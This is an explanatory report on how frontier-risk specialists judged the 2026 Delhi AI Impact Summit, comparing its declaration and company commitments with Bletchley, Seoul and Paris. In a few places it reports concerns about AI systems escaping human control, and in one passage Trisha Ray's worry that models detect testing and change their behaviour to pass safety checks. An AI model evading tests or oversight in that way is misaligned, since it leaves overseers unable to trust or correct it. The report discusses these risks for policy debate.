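# How AI safety researchers and frontier-risk organizations assessed the Delhi AI Impact Summit

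## What critics of the Paris summit had asked for, and what Delhi produced

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of international AI meetings that Britain began in 2023, and the first held in the Global South. Britain started the series to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems that companies have built or are about to build. The concern was frontier risks, the severe dangers these systems might pose by helping people carry out biological or cyber attacks, or through a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. India instead emphasized access to AI, development, languages and a voice for poorer countries. People who work on frontier risks had already complained that the third summit, in Paris, neglected their subject,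 and some had said publicly what the next one should do.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The European Union and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The signatories called many risks of AI "inherently international in nature", according to Computer Weekly, and resolved to address them together. Governments and companies also agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues write in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models.

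The most important promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. The companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to assess severe risks and set limits they would not cross. According to the UK government, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists further promises to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and publish a safety framework before the next summit. Four more companies signed later, and twelve had published a policy by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier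 AI Safety Policies*.

France then changed the focus of the summits. Its AI Action Summit brought more than 1,000 participants to Paris in February 2025, whereas Britain had capped its guest list at 100. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The themes were investment, culture, the environment and making AI accessible to everyone, including the Global South. Much of what people now associate with Delhi was therefore on the programme a year earlier. India co-chaired the Paris meeting, where its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "governance and standards" to manage risks, as the Indian news site The Wire reported.

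About 60 countries and regional bodies endorsed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The American delegation reportedly disliked its multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hasty legislation could kill the technology. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

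Singh and colleagues counted 15 uses of the phrase "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in Delhi's. This is a crude measure that doesn't account for the length of each text. Caroli wrote at the time that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents in Paris, but the Paris statement still used the phrase, though less often than the earlier declarations.

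### The complaints about Paris

The most specific complaint came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had signed in Seoul. In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris summit, he called it a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects that should top the next summit's agenda.

Amodei's first request was that democracies keep the lead in AI, so that authoritarian states could not use it for military dominance. He wanted more attention to the supply chain, above all chips and the machines that make them.

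The second was security, by which Amodei meant both misuse, such as a terrorist group getting help with a biological or chemical weapon, and the "autonomous risks" of powerful systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Anthropic welcomed the safety plans that companies had committed to in Seoul, but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them and to help measure the dangers, with outside evaluators taking part.

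The third was economic disruption. Amodei thought advanced AI might cause the largest change to the world's labour market in history. Anthropic had that week released its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use its models for. Amodei wanted governments to begin with similar monitoring, using their much greater resources, and eventually to make policy for sharing the gains.

The urgency came from Amodei's forecast that AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The summit after Paris might therefore be the last one before such systems existed. The three demands are hard to combine in one summit programme, though, because security risks call for agreement with China, and the first demand is partly about staying ahead of it.

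The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, went further than Amodei and urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it found vague and unambitious. *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies's Euronews report from the summit, quotes the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, describing the statement as "appeasing words that lack substance". Tegmark said the next summit "must reset the conversation" and push for AI that is secure and controllable.

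Other critics whom Davies interviewed had different things in mind. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, agreed that the statement failed to deal with real risks and harms, but was speaking of harms that existing systems already cause. Leslie also wanted more discussion of inequality: fair terms of trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and access to computing power, especially in the Global South. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique objected that words like "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing until governments agree on what they mean by them. (Galissaire did like the environmental pledge.)

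The critics of Paris therefore had no single list of demands. Someone who shared Leslie's second complaint could have read India's agenda as an answer to it. Tegmark and Amodei had asked for something else, and people concerned with frontier risks would judge Delhi against those requests.

Those people had been in Paris. The first International AI Safety Report came out a week before the summit, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who coordinated it, discussed it at one side event after another. Several of these events dealt with loss of control, but Caroli argued that this conversation now took place "far from the center stage". Many companies had kept their Seoul promises, but none presented its safety framework at the summit, and they showed new products instead. Some European officials were so discouraged by the lack of results that they told CSIS they were considering calling for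 an end to the summits.

### Delhi's size and structure

The Delhi summit was by far the largest of the series. Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government, and over $200 billion in investment announcements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all spoke. China sent hardly anyone because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, the TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo (2026) described both the Delhi and Paris summits as trade fairs and advertisements for their hosts as much as diplomatic meetings.

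India organised the agenda under three themes (People, Planet and Progress) and seven working groups, one of which covered safety. The Carnegie Endowment lists the groups as economic growth and social good; democratisation of AI resources; science; human capital; inclusion for social empowerment; resilience, innovation and efficiency; and safe and trusted AI. An Indian official or expert chaired each group alongside co-chairs from other countries.

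### The New Delhi Declaration

The governments' joint statement has a section for each of the seven groups. The safety section is two short paragraphs headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the group was called "Safe and Trusted AI". In the first paragraph, the signatories affirm that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the foundation for public trust and economic benefits (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while serving the public interest. In the second, they acknowledge the working group's two products.

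The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It contains nothing about weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, and does not refer by name to Bletchley or the Seoul commitments. The closest it comes to any of these is half a sentence noting that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", which does not specify the aspects.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to member states' delegates on 10 February, has the same two paragraphs word for word, so nobody cut stronger language from this passage during the summit. If an earlier version was stronger, negotiators had weakened it at least six days before the summit opened.

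The declaration is not binding, and its signatories mostly "recognize" or "take note of" initiatives, nearly all of which they describe as voluntary. These include a charter on spreading access to AI, a library of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

Press reports disagree about how many signed, because governments kept joining. GDN Online gave 86 countries and two international organisations, which matches the official total of 88 for 21 February. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, with Bangladesh added. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's own list is the fullest, with 92 entries: 90 countries, the European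 Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It is undated but includes Colombia, which was not among the 91, so it must be later than 24 February. Singh and colleagues' table has two countries too many, with 92 plus the two organisations.

Both governments that had refused to sign in Paris signed in Delhi, as did the rest of the G7, China and Russia. The United States could sign without reversing its opposition to global governance of AI, because the text is non-binding and mentions respect for national sovereignty and national laws. White House official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi that the country would "totally reject" such governance, according to Brookings.

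### What the safety working group made

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the safety group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were governments and international organisations; no companies took part. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview Carnegie India published in June, covers what the group produced.

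The Trusted AI Commons is a planned online repository of benchmarks, testing protocols and advice on good practice, meant to help, for example, a health ministry with little money or data check an AI system before using it. Singh and colleagues call the group's proposal an "AI Safety Commons", a name the declaration does not use. Ravindran said that the group had not received enough money to develop new tools, and that for now the repository would gather and publicise tools made by others. Four months after the summit it had still not opened. Some material was on its way, as the OECD, together with the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla and others, had invited developers to submit open-source tools for assessing safety and security by the end of March.

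The other product is a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists the issues a national AI policy should address and leaves each country to decide how. The list includes regulation, training and the supply of computing power, because Ravindran thinks poorer countries have to care about enabling AI as much as about restraining it. Ravindran said "almost none" of the countries that supported the note would have done so if it had been prescriptive.

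Both products are mainly for countries that use AI systems. As Ravindran described them, neither sets limits on the companies that build the most capable systems.

### What the companies signed

Those companies made a separate set of two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February.

Under the first commitment, companies will study how people use their AI systems and publish anonymous, aggregated results by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. This is meant to give governments better evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, companies will improve the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultures. They are to build datasets and benchmarks for this with governments, though Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’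 endorsed at global summit* notes that each signatory keeps "flexibility" over its tools and methods. The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects in its review of the summit, *The Big Picture* (2026), that companies will report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about their practices.

Reporters disagreed about whether to treat these pledges as safety commitments. Fortune (2026) listed them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", while Perrigo observed that they made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. Perrigo is right about the content, since neither pledge involves assessing a severe danger or holding back a model. The first does overlap with one of Amodei's three demands, measuring economic effects, but Amodei had wanted governments to do the measuring. For Anthropic,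 that pledge also meant continuing work it had been doing since the week of the Paris summit.

Thirteen companies signed the Delhi commitments. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists all seven of those foreign firms among the original Seoul signatories, and nothing in the Delhi text releases them from their Seoul commitments.

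More companies might have signed. Ravindran told Singh that the process was "unfortunately sidetracked when two companies declined to sign", but did not name them or explain their reasons. They cannot be identified from the Asia Group's list, because it omits not only several companies that signed in Seoul but also two of the thirteen that signed in Delhi.

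## The case that Delhi pushed frontier safety aside

The Delhi summit disappointed most of the frontier-risk specialists who commented on it, as some of them had predicted. They complained that it covered too many subjects or had turned into a trade fair, though hardly any objected to giving poorer countries a voice. Some came away thinking that most governments didn't believe AI would get much more capable.

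### Predictions before the summit

The newsletter Transformer, in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), predicted little progress on governance. Abhishek Singh, head of the government's India AI Mission and one of the lead organisers, told its reporter that the event had three goals. The first was to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, and the second was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". Transformer noted that wider access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, particularly for the Global South, came last. The programme covered almost every large question about AI, and safety, the sole focus of the first two summits, was now one topic among many.

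Nicolas Miailhe worried that this would lead to "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Miailhe co-founded AI Safety Connect, which brings officials, companies and researchers together on AI safety and held events alongside the summit. He said a good consultant who saw seven working groups would tell the organisers to push one thing, maybe two. He objected to the summit's breadth but had no quarrel with its host or guest list. At a briefing during the summit, he presented the event as a turning point for the Global South, according to CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

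Abhishek Singh rejected the charge that the summit lacked focus and said that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table". But he told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that the risks still existed and cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence. His reason for moving on was that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

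That isn't a strong reason, because the fear at Bletchley was partly about models that nobody had built yet, and two years without a catastrophe are little evidence about the next ones. A week before the article came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

In Transformer's article, Lucia Velasco, of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. If a new model had shown signs of "rogue behavior", she said, it wouldn't make sense to talk about it with every government. Most developing countries also worry more about getting access to AI than about catastrophes. Velasco and her co-authors had therefore proposed two tracks the year before, a small group of leading countries and companies to deal with the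 safety of advanced AI, and a broader track to explore how AI can serve the public interest. In Transformer's view, Bletchley and Seoul had resembled the small group, while Paris and Delhi moved towards the broader track, which the UN and others already served well.

This is the critics' best argument against the format, because it explains how inviting more participants could crowd out safety even if nobody intended it. But it doesn't fit the history perfectly. Transformer counts only two countries, the United States and China, as able to develop frontier models. By that count, 26 of the 28 governments that signed at Bletchley could not develop frontier models either, yet they still agreed on a declaration about frontier risks.

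Transformer nevertheless expected Delhi to improve marginally on Paris, because safety at least had a working group with something to deliver. Several interviewees hoped the event would get officials used to discussing frontier risks. One governance expert was glad just that the series would continue, because governments might want such a forum if something bad happened in "2029 or whatever".

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, was more pessimistic, and its *India AI Impact Summit 2026* warned of a "real risk that safety disappears from the agenda entirely". The group wanted mandatory independent evaluations before companies deploy their most powerful systems, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments between countries. Its petition had reached 1,000 signatures four days before the opening, according to PauseAI's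 *1.000+ signatures and counting!* (2026), a small number for a meeting of this size. Delhi met none of the three demands. PauseAI's explanation for such failures does not involve inclusion; it is that governments protect their national AI industries unless citizens push them to do otherwise.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the summit was the wrong place to seek international governance. He wrote in *What AI Summits Are For* that the summit risked overextending itself, but he gave two deeper reasons for expecting no agreement: AI had outgrown any single-issue forum, and the United States and China would fight off outsiders' attempts to control its pace. If Leicht is right, a narrower agenda in Delhi would have focused the discussion but still produced no agreement.

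### Complaints made in Delhi

AI Safety Connect gathered about 250 people for a day of panels and workshops on 18 February. Cyrus Hodes, its other co-founder, said there that the word safety "keeps missing from the title and, we fear, from the agenda", according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

A summit's title is a poor guide to its attention to safety. Only the Bletchley meeting had "safety" in its name, and the AI Seoul Summit, which didn't, produced the strongest company promises of the series. Hodes was right to be more cautious about the agenda ("we fear"), because AI Safety Connect itself had a ministerial-level panel in the main programme two days later. A fairer complaint is that safety had become less prominent. Hodes was talking about the whole series of summits and did not blame India or its emphasis on development.

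When Miailhe said at the same event that safety was "clearly not the priority", he was describing the race to build more capable systems, not the summit. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned the audience that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years rather than decades. At a session on the report, he discussed AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with access to the internet and a user's passwords. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Bengio's warnings are reasons to want a summit that deals with frontier risks, but he was not assessing this one.

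The most quoted line of the week came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm, but that none can do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. He blames governments because only they can stop such a race. He had come to Delhi because it helps if each government understands the problem, which is an argument for inviting many of them.

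Russell judged what the summit produced much less harshly. He told Fortune it was "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments at all, and he hoped the commitments would begin a process leading to binding international agreements, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, criticised the summit directly while it was still going on. *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas", where safety and security, which had once defined the meetings, now had to compete with promises to speed up AI and spread it. Chatham House blamed the summit's breadth and size, and recommended working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings before taking them to large ones. Its examples included the International AI Safety Report and talks among scientists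 on "red lines", meaning risks that no country should accept. But it warned that small groups can reproduce the power inequalities that hinder AI governance, and it thought an imperfect summit was better than none.

### Seoul's promises beside Delhi's

The most detailed criticism came after the summit from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Part of its analysis compares what companies promised in Seoul with what they promised in Delhi.

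The Seoul commitments require a company to look for dangers, set a limit in advance on how much danger is acceptable, and hold back any model that exceeds it. The Delhi commitments cover usage data and testing in more languages, so a company could fully meet both and still release a model it knew to be dangerous. IAPS called the change from Seoul to Delhi a retreat.

The word fairly describes what the summit asked for. It would be too strong if it suggested that Delhi cancelled anything, since the Seoul promises still stood, though IAPS adds that companies had kept them unevenly.

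IAPS also contrasted the summit's declaration with forecasts of how soon advanced AI could arrive. It found the declaration largely aspirational, with language taken from past UN resolutions and no reference to frontier AI or its risks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Delhi that the world might be "a couple of years away" from early forms of superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental tasks, could arrive within five years. Perrigo noted that Hassabis had said five to ten a year earlier. The next summit is in 2027, so if Altman is even roughly right, governments have perhaps one or two more meetings before early superintelligence exists.

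Forecasts of superintelligence can help executives sell their products. Perrigo described the company heads as "in dealmaking mode" and mostly praising India's prospects. They also spoke to a hall that was more than half empty, after last-minute restrictions on entry. But a government can doubt Altman's dates and still think a joint statement should mention the possibility of superintelligence.

IAPS described all this as a continuing official shift away from frontier topics, which implies that the shift began before Delhi. It didn't argue that attention to poorer countries had caused the shift.

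The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank, had a similar complaint about the declaration. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") takes the word "chakras" from the organisers, who used it for the seven themes. CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" 15 times in the declaration and found the text's weakness odd, because the heads of the three leading companies had all just called for more international oversight. Altman had suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and Hassabis wanted minimum standards shared across countries. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought an enforced global treaty that included China was possible.

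CeSIA overstated the agreement among industry leaders when it concluded that they wanted a binding framework, since minimum standards need not be binding. It attributed the weak text partly to the Trump administration's opposition to global governance and, again, did not blame the inclusion agenda. The same newsletter noted a report in TIME that Anthropic, under competitive pressure, had dropped its pledge never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures. Anthropic had signed in both Seoul and Delhi, and the reported change came within days of the Delhi summit, which had asked for no new rules.

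### Risks discussed in the corridors

Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that delegates in Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". He complained that the governments had left all of this out of the official outcome. He can't have been objecting to inclusion, because Aguirre and Tegmark (2026), who lead the institute, had asked India before the summit to bring the Global South into joint evaluations of extreme-risk capabilities.

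Two safety-minded attendees from India, both new to policy work, also heard panellists in the main programme keep to generalities on stage, though some were far more candid about serious risks in private. Their criticism was of the format. They liked the free entry and open admission, but wanted more technical people on the panels and separate tracks for different audiences. They found AI Safety Connect's event better organised and more substantial. In its workshop on red lines, however, almost everybody agreed, the proposed lines were ones that hardly anyone would dispute, and nobody explained how to enforce them. They thought neither event reflected how fast AI was advancing. If they are right, giving safety specialists a larger share of the main programme would not have been enough.

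The organisers can point out that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions fell under safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, according to notes the Carnegie Endowment published with its interview of Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the safety working group. That category is very broad, and a session on cross-border collaboration need not have dealt with danger. Even if a large share of the sessions had been about safety itself, that would not answer Brakel's argument that the talk had no effect on what governments signed.

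### Whether inclusion was to blame

Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, came closest to saying that Delhi had given up safety for inclusion. Its staff, who attended, wrote in *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* that the summit "traded governance ambition for broad-based access and widespread optimism", though they acknowledged "genuine wins". By access they seem to have meant the openness of the event, which had 400 official sessions, as much as access to the technology. They also wrote that India chose to focus on investment, promote uses of AI and give everyone a platform, so they put a good part of the blame on the trade-fair format.

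Some advocates of inclusion were also unhappy with the summit. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that sessions on solidarity and societal impact had never been central to the summits and now seemed to have been pushed out altogether, and that Delhi looked like a continuation of Paris. This suggests that commerce took the time and attention that both safety and inclusion advocates wanted.

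After the event, Leicht offered a different explanation in *The Delhi Gap*, which described two conferences in one. The first was an energetic trade show that drew hundreds of thousands of people and could as well have been about solar panels. The second was a meeting of leaders about rapid progress at the frontier, and almost nobody came except the AI companies and the American delegation. Leicht thought most governments believed that the best models had reached a plateau or soon would, that most of the money lay in applying AI across the economy, and that a "good enough" domestic model would do for nearly every purpose. A government that believed all this would have little reason to devote a summit to loss of control.

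Others reported much the same. According to the description of the podcast episode *Dean on the AI Action Summit in India* (2026), Dean Ball, who has written on AI policy with Leicht, found countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria interested in public services, agriculture and affordable open-source models. They largely dismissed the questions Ball considered most urgent, including audits of AI companies and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. In *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed another person's summary that Delhi was a great event for a world in which AI never substantially advances. According to that summary, Altman warned people that they weren't ready and they ignored him.

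This criticism comes closest to the content of the inclusion agenda, although it targets a belief about AI and not the wish to share the technology. Leicht reported that the governments were sceptical because the people telling them that frontier models would be indispensable were also trying to sell them those models. He found the conflict of interest unfortunate but didn't think it made the forecasts wrong. He had once expected better models to change officials' minds, but he left Delhi convinced that only real effects, such as accidents or economic disruption, would do so. He also believed these effects would come too late for governments to prepare.

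## The case that inclusion can support frontier safety

Some people who share the critics' fears about frontier AI thought India's agenda could help. Defenders of the summit made three claims that don't depend on one another: that safety needs more countries involved, that Delhi did discuss safety in another form, and that the companies were willing to cooperate.

### More countries

A government with no frontier AI company of its own can still decide what it buys and what companies may sell to its citizens, even though it cannot limit how anyone trains the most capable models. Several ideas in the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) rely on that power. The institute had urged countries to reject the Paris statement, but on the day before the Delhi summit opened, it commended India's leadership and presented its own concerns under the summit's themes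 of People, Planet and Progress.

Under People, the institute wanted every country to be able to audit and govern the AI systems used within its borders, wherever the developer was based, and presented this as a matter of national independence. A country that can't test a foreign model has to trust someone else's assessment, even though people might use the model to make a biological weapon or manipulate the public. This was a shrewd argument to make in Delhi, where, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), "AI sovereignty" was a major theme.

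Under Progress, the institute asked for joint testing of extreme-risk capabilities and for developing countries to take part in international work on biosecurity and loss of control. Under Planet, it asked for energy-efficient and more widely distributed computing, which has little to do with frontier risks.

The boldest proposal was that emerging economies pool their buying power. The institute put India's consumer market at 900 million people and thought that India and others could together demand safety documents from foreign developers, and might also insist on tests for catastrophic risk before a model's release. Velasco had asked why a superpower would discuss a dangerous model with a country far behind it in AI, and one possible answer is that the country is a large customer. According to Brookings, the American delegation promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models in Delhi,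 so the buyers had some bargaining power.

Buying power has limits as a safety measure. It works only if buyers are willing to go without the product, and many governments in Delhi wanted more access to AI. It also applies only when a company wants to sell a model, but a company could lose control of a model it uses only internally. The summit also made little use of buying power. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the companies' commitments "lightweight", and two companies still declined to sign them.

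The institute also wanted senior officials to receive a closed-door briefing on a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. And it wanted more frequent summits, because AI was developing too fast for annual ones.

The institute expected the Delhi summit to produce an action plan for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research facility run by several states, like the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Researchers would need the capacity to evaluate safety before they got access to its computing power and models. Two months after the summit, Singh and colleagues were still only suggesting that Switzerland start a discussion about a CERN-like institution that would audit AI models. The institute had found a way to fit its proposals into India's agenda, but governments mostly did not act on them. The summit declaration also left out joint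 testing for extreme risks and collective demands for safety documents.

### A neglected part of the world

Some specialists thought the safety field was partly at fault. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Transformer before the summit that the field had done a poor job of bringing the Global South into its conversation, "which is a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, similarly said that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included the expertise of developing countries or the conditions people face there.

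For the Delhi summit, Adams and several partners prepared a remedy, a research network on AI safety for the Global South. They launched it on 20 February as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its other founders are Digital Futures Lab, ITS Rio, the International Innovation Corps and Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras.

At the launch, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, called the network "timely but also late". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), he complained that the Global South had always been outside the safety conversation. He said Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of AI safety institutes. He also argued that benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) give power to whoever writes them, so a handful of institutions should not decide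 which risks to measure.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a failure that a laboratory in San Francisco or London could easily overlook. If a pregnant woman in Malawi tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken, she needs to get to a clinic. But the local expression literally means that she has thrown away water, and a chatbot tested mainly in English may not recognise the emergency.

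It is a long way from this to loss of control, and so are the network's first five projects. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, listed them as:

- tests of how well AI works in more languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve incident reporting;
- work on public procurement;
- better evaluation methods, including a study of effects on labour markets;
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers.

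None is about weapons, cyber attacks or systems that escape human control. In May, Digital Futures Lab announced in *Issue #32* of its newsletter that the network would also produce a Global South AI Safety Report on how people build, use and maintain AI systems in these countries and what risks follow. That sounds like more work that is useful but different from frontier safety work.

The language tests have the clearest potential connection to frontier risks. The Future of Life Institute warned that systems trained mostly on data from richer countries may have safety gaps "harmful to all". For example, if a model refused to help with a pathogen in English but agreed in Swahili, the pathogen would spread beyond Swahili speakers. Researchers who learn to test models in neglected languages could look for such gaps, though Thigo pointed out that they would need more computing power and more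 people trained to find a system's flaws by attacking it.

The other connection is procurement. Aneja hoped governments could use their purchases to set a standard for responsible innovation, which resembles the institute's plan to use market power. Companies might need that pressure. "There is no penalty of not being safe," Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, said at the launch. He said companies would not give safety enough attention until it affected their costs.

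Before the summit, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued more broadly that India was wrong to treat safety as one theme among seven, because the others depended on it. Her example was an AI adviser for small farmers. Its developers might train it to be accurate on average, but a confidently wrong forecast in an unusual season could ruin a family. Ray also worried about models that can detect testing and change their behaviour, since a dangerous system might then pass national safety tests. That problem would affect a country that wants AI for its farms as much as one that fears a catastrophe. Ray noted that India's AI safety institute was still missing from the agenda.

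Nicolas Miailhe had worried that covering so many subjects would dilute the summit. According to Voice&Data, he also told a session in Delhi that India faced both immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, and the risks of a race towards artificial general intelligence.

### What Delhi counted as safety

Balaraman Ravindran made the fullest defence of what the summit did. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, who interviewed him in June, introduced him by saying that the common account, in which India left frontier risks behind, was "not right". Both had some stake in the question, since Ravindran had chaired the safety working group and Carnegie India had been a "knowledge partner" to another of the summit's groups.

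Ravindran agreed that the emphasis had changed and thought the change was right. He said existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, is "fine as a topic" for countries that don't depend on AI for basic services. But developing countries have a chance to use AI to improve health care, education and government services for many people. He thought it would be wrong to open a conversation with them by announcing "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". He would encourage them to use the technology and work out the necessary safeguards as they go.

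This is sensible advice for persuading sceptical governments. A health minister who relies on an AI system has a practical reason to ask who controls it and how it might fail, and may be more willing to hear about worse dangers later. But Ravindran's example of a 0.0001% risk makes the choice look easier than it is, because hardly anyone would open a summit with a one-in-a-million danger. Stuart Russell, who compared the AI race to Russian roulette the same week, clearly had a larger risk in mind. Ravindran also said he did not think AI was ready to act independently and wasn't sure it would be in his lifetime. Someone who expects such systems within a few years would want to raise the subject sooner.

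Even if existential risk was the wrong topic to open with, governments could have discussed it later in the week and mentioned it in their declaration. Ravindran's argument doesn't explain why they left it out. Singh and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to the summit, write that India did not push to include safety in the text.

As his main evidence, Ravindran said that "more than 60 percent, I would say" of the events had focused on "issues such as access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That wording comes from the transcript and is looser than the published notes, which leave out access.

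Access was a central aim of the inclusion agenda. If a session on cheaper computing power counts as a safety session, more time for access can never mean less time for safety, so Ravindran's figure can't be used to answer the critics' complaint. It was also an estimate he made in conversation. It may fairly reflect how many sessions dealt with making AI useful and trustworthy, but it provides almost no information about how much attention frontier risks received.

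The programme itself is better evidence. Its track on international AI safety coordination ended with ministers and safety experts discussing how developing countries could act together instead of remaining "rule-takers", according to the Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies and civil society groups, held an official session on monitoring AI agents. Speakers came from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*. Brookings, whose staff attended, found that safety "still played a part", mainly in talk of testing and standards. These examples show that the summit addressed frontier risks, but not how much attention they received.

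By June, Ravindran had a stronger argument than the one about percentages. New models had proved able to find and exploit software flaws by themselves. He said people had not really expected this, but he did not think it catastrophic, because defenders could use the same tools to repair their software first. But India would have to depend on foreign models to do that, and the companies with the most capable ones had restricted access to them. For a country in this position, access to AI and protection from it are hard to separate. Ravindran suggested that India try to become a third frontier power, or bargain with access to its large market. In February, the Future of Life Institute had recommended using that market to promote safety.

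### Amodei in Delhi

Ravindran also praised the companies' cooperation. He said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had all supported the idea of the Trusted AI Commons, and he objected to treating companies as "the big bad wolf". But supporting a free library of testing tools requires little of them. Dario Amodei's conduct is more interesting because he had said after the Paris summit exactly what the next one should do.

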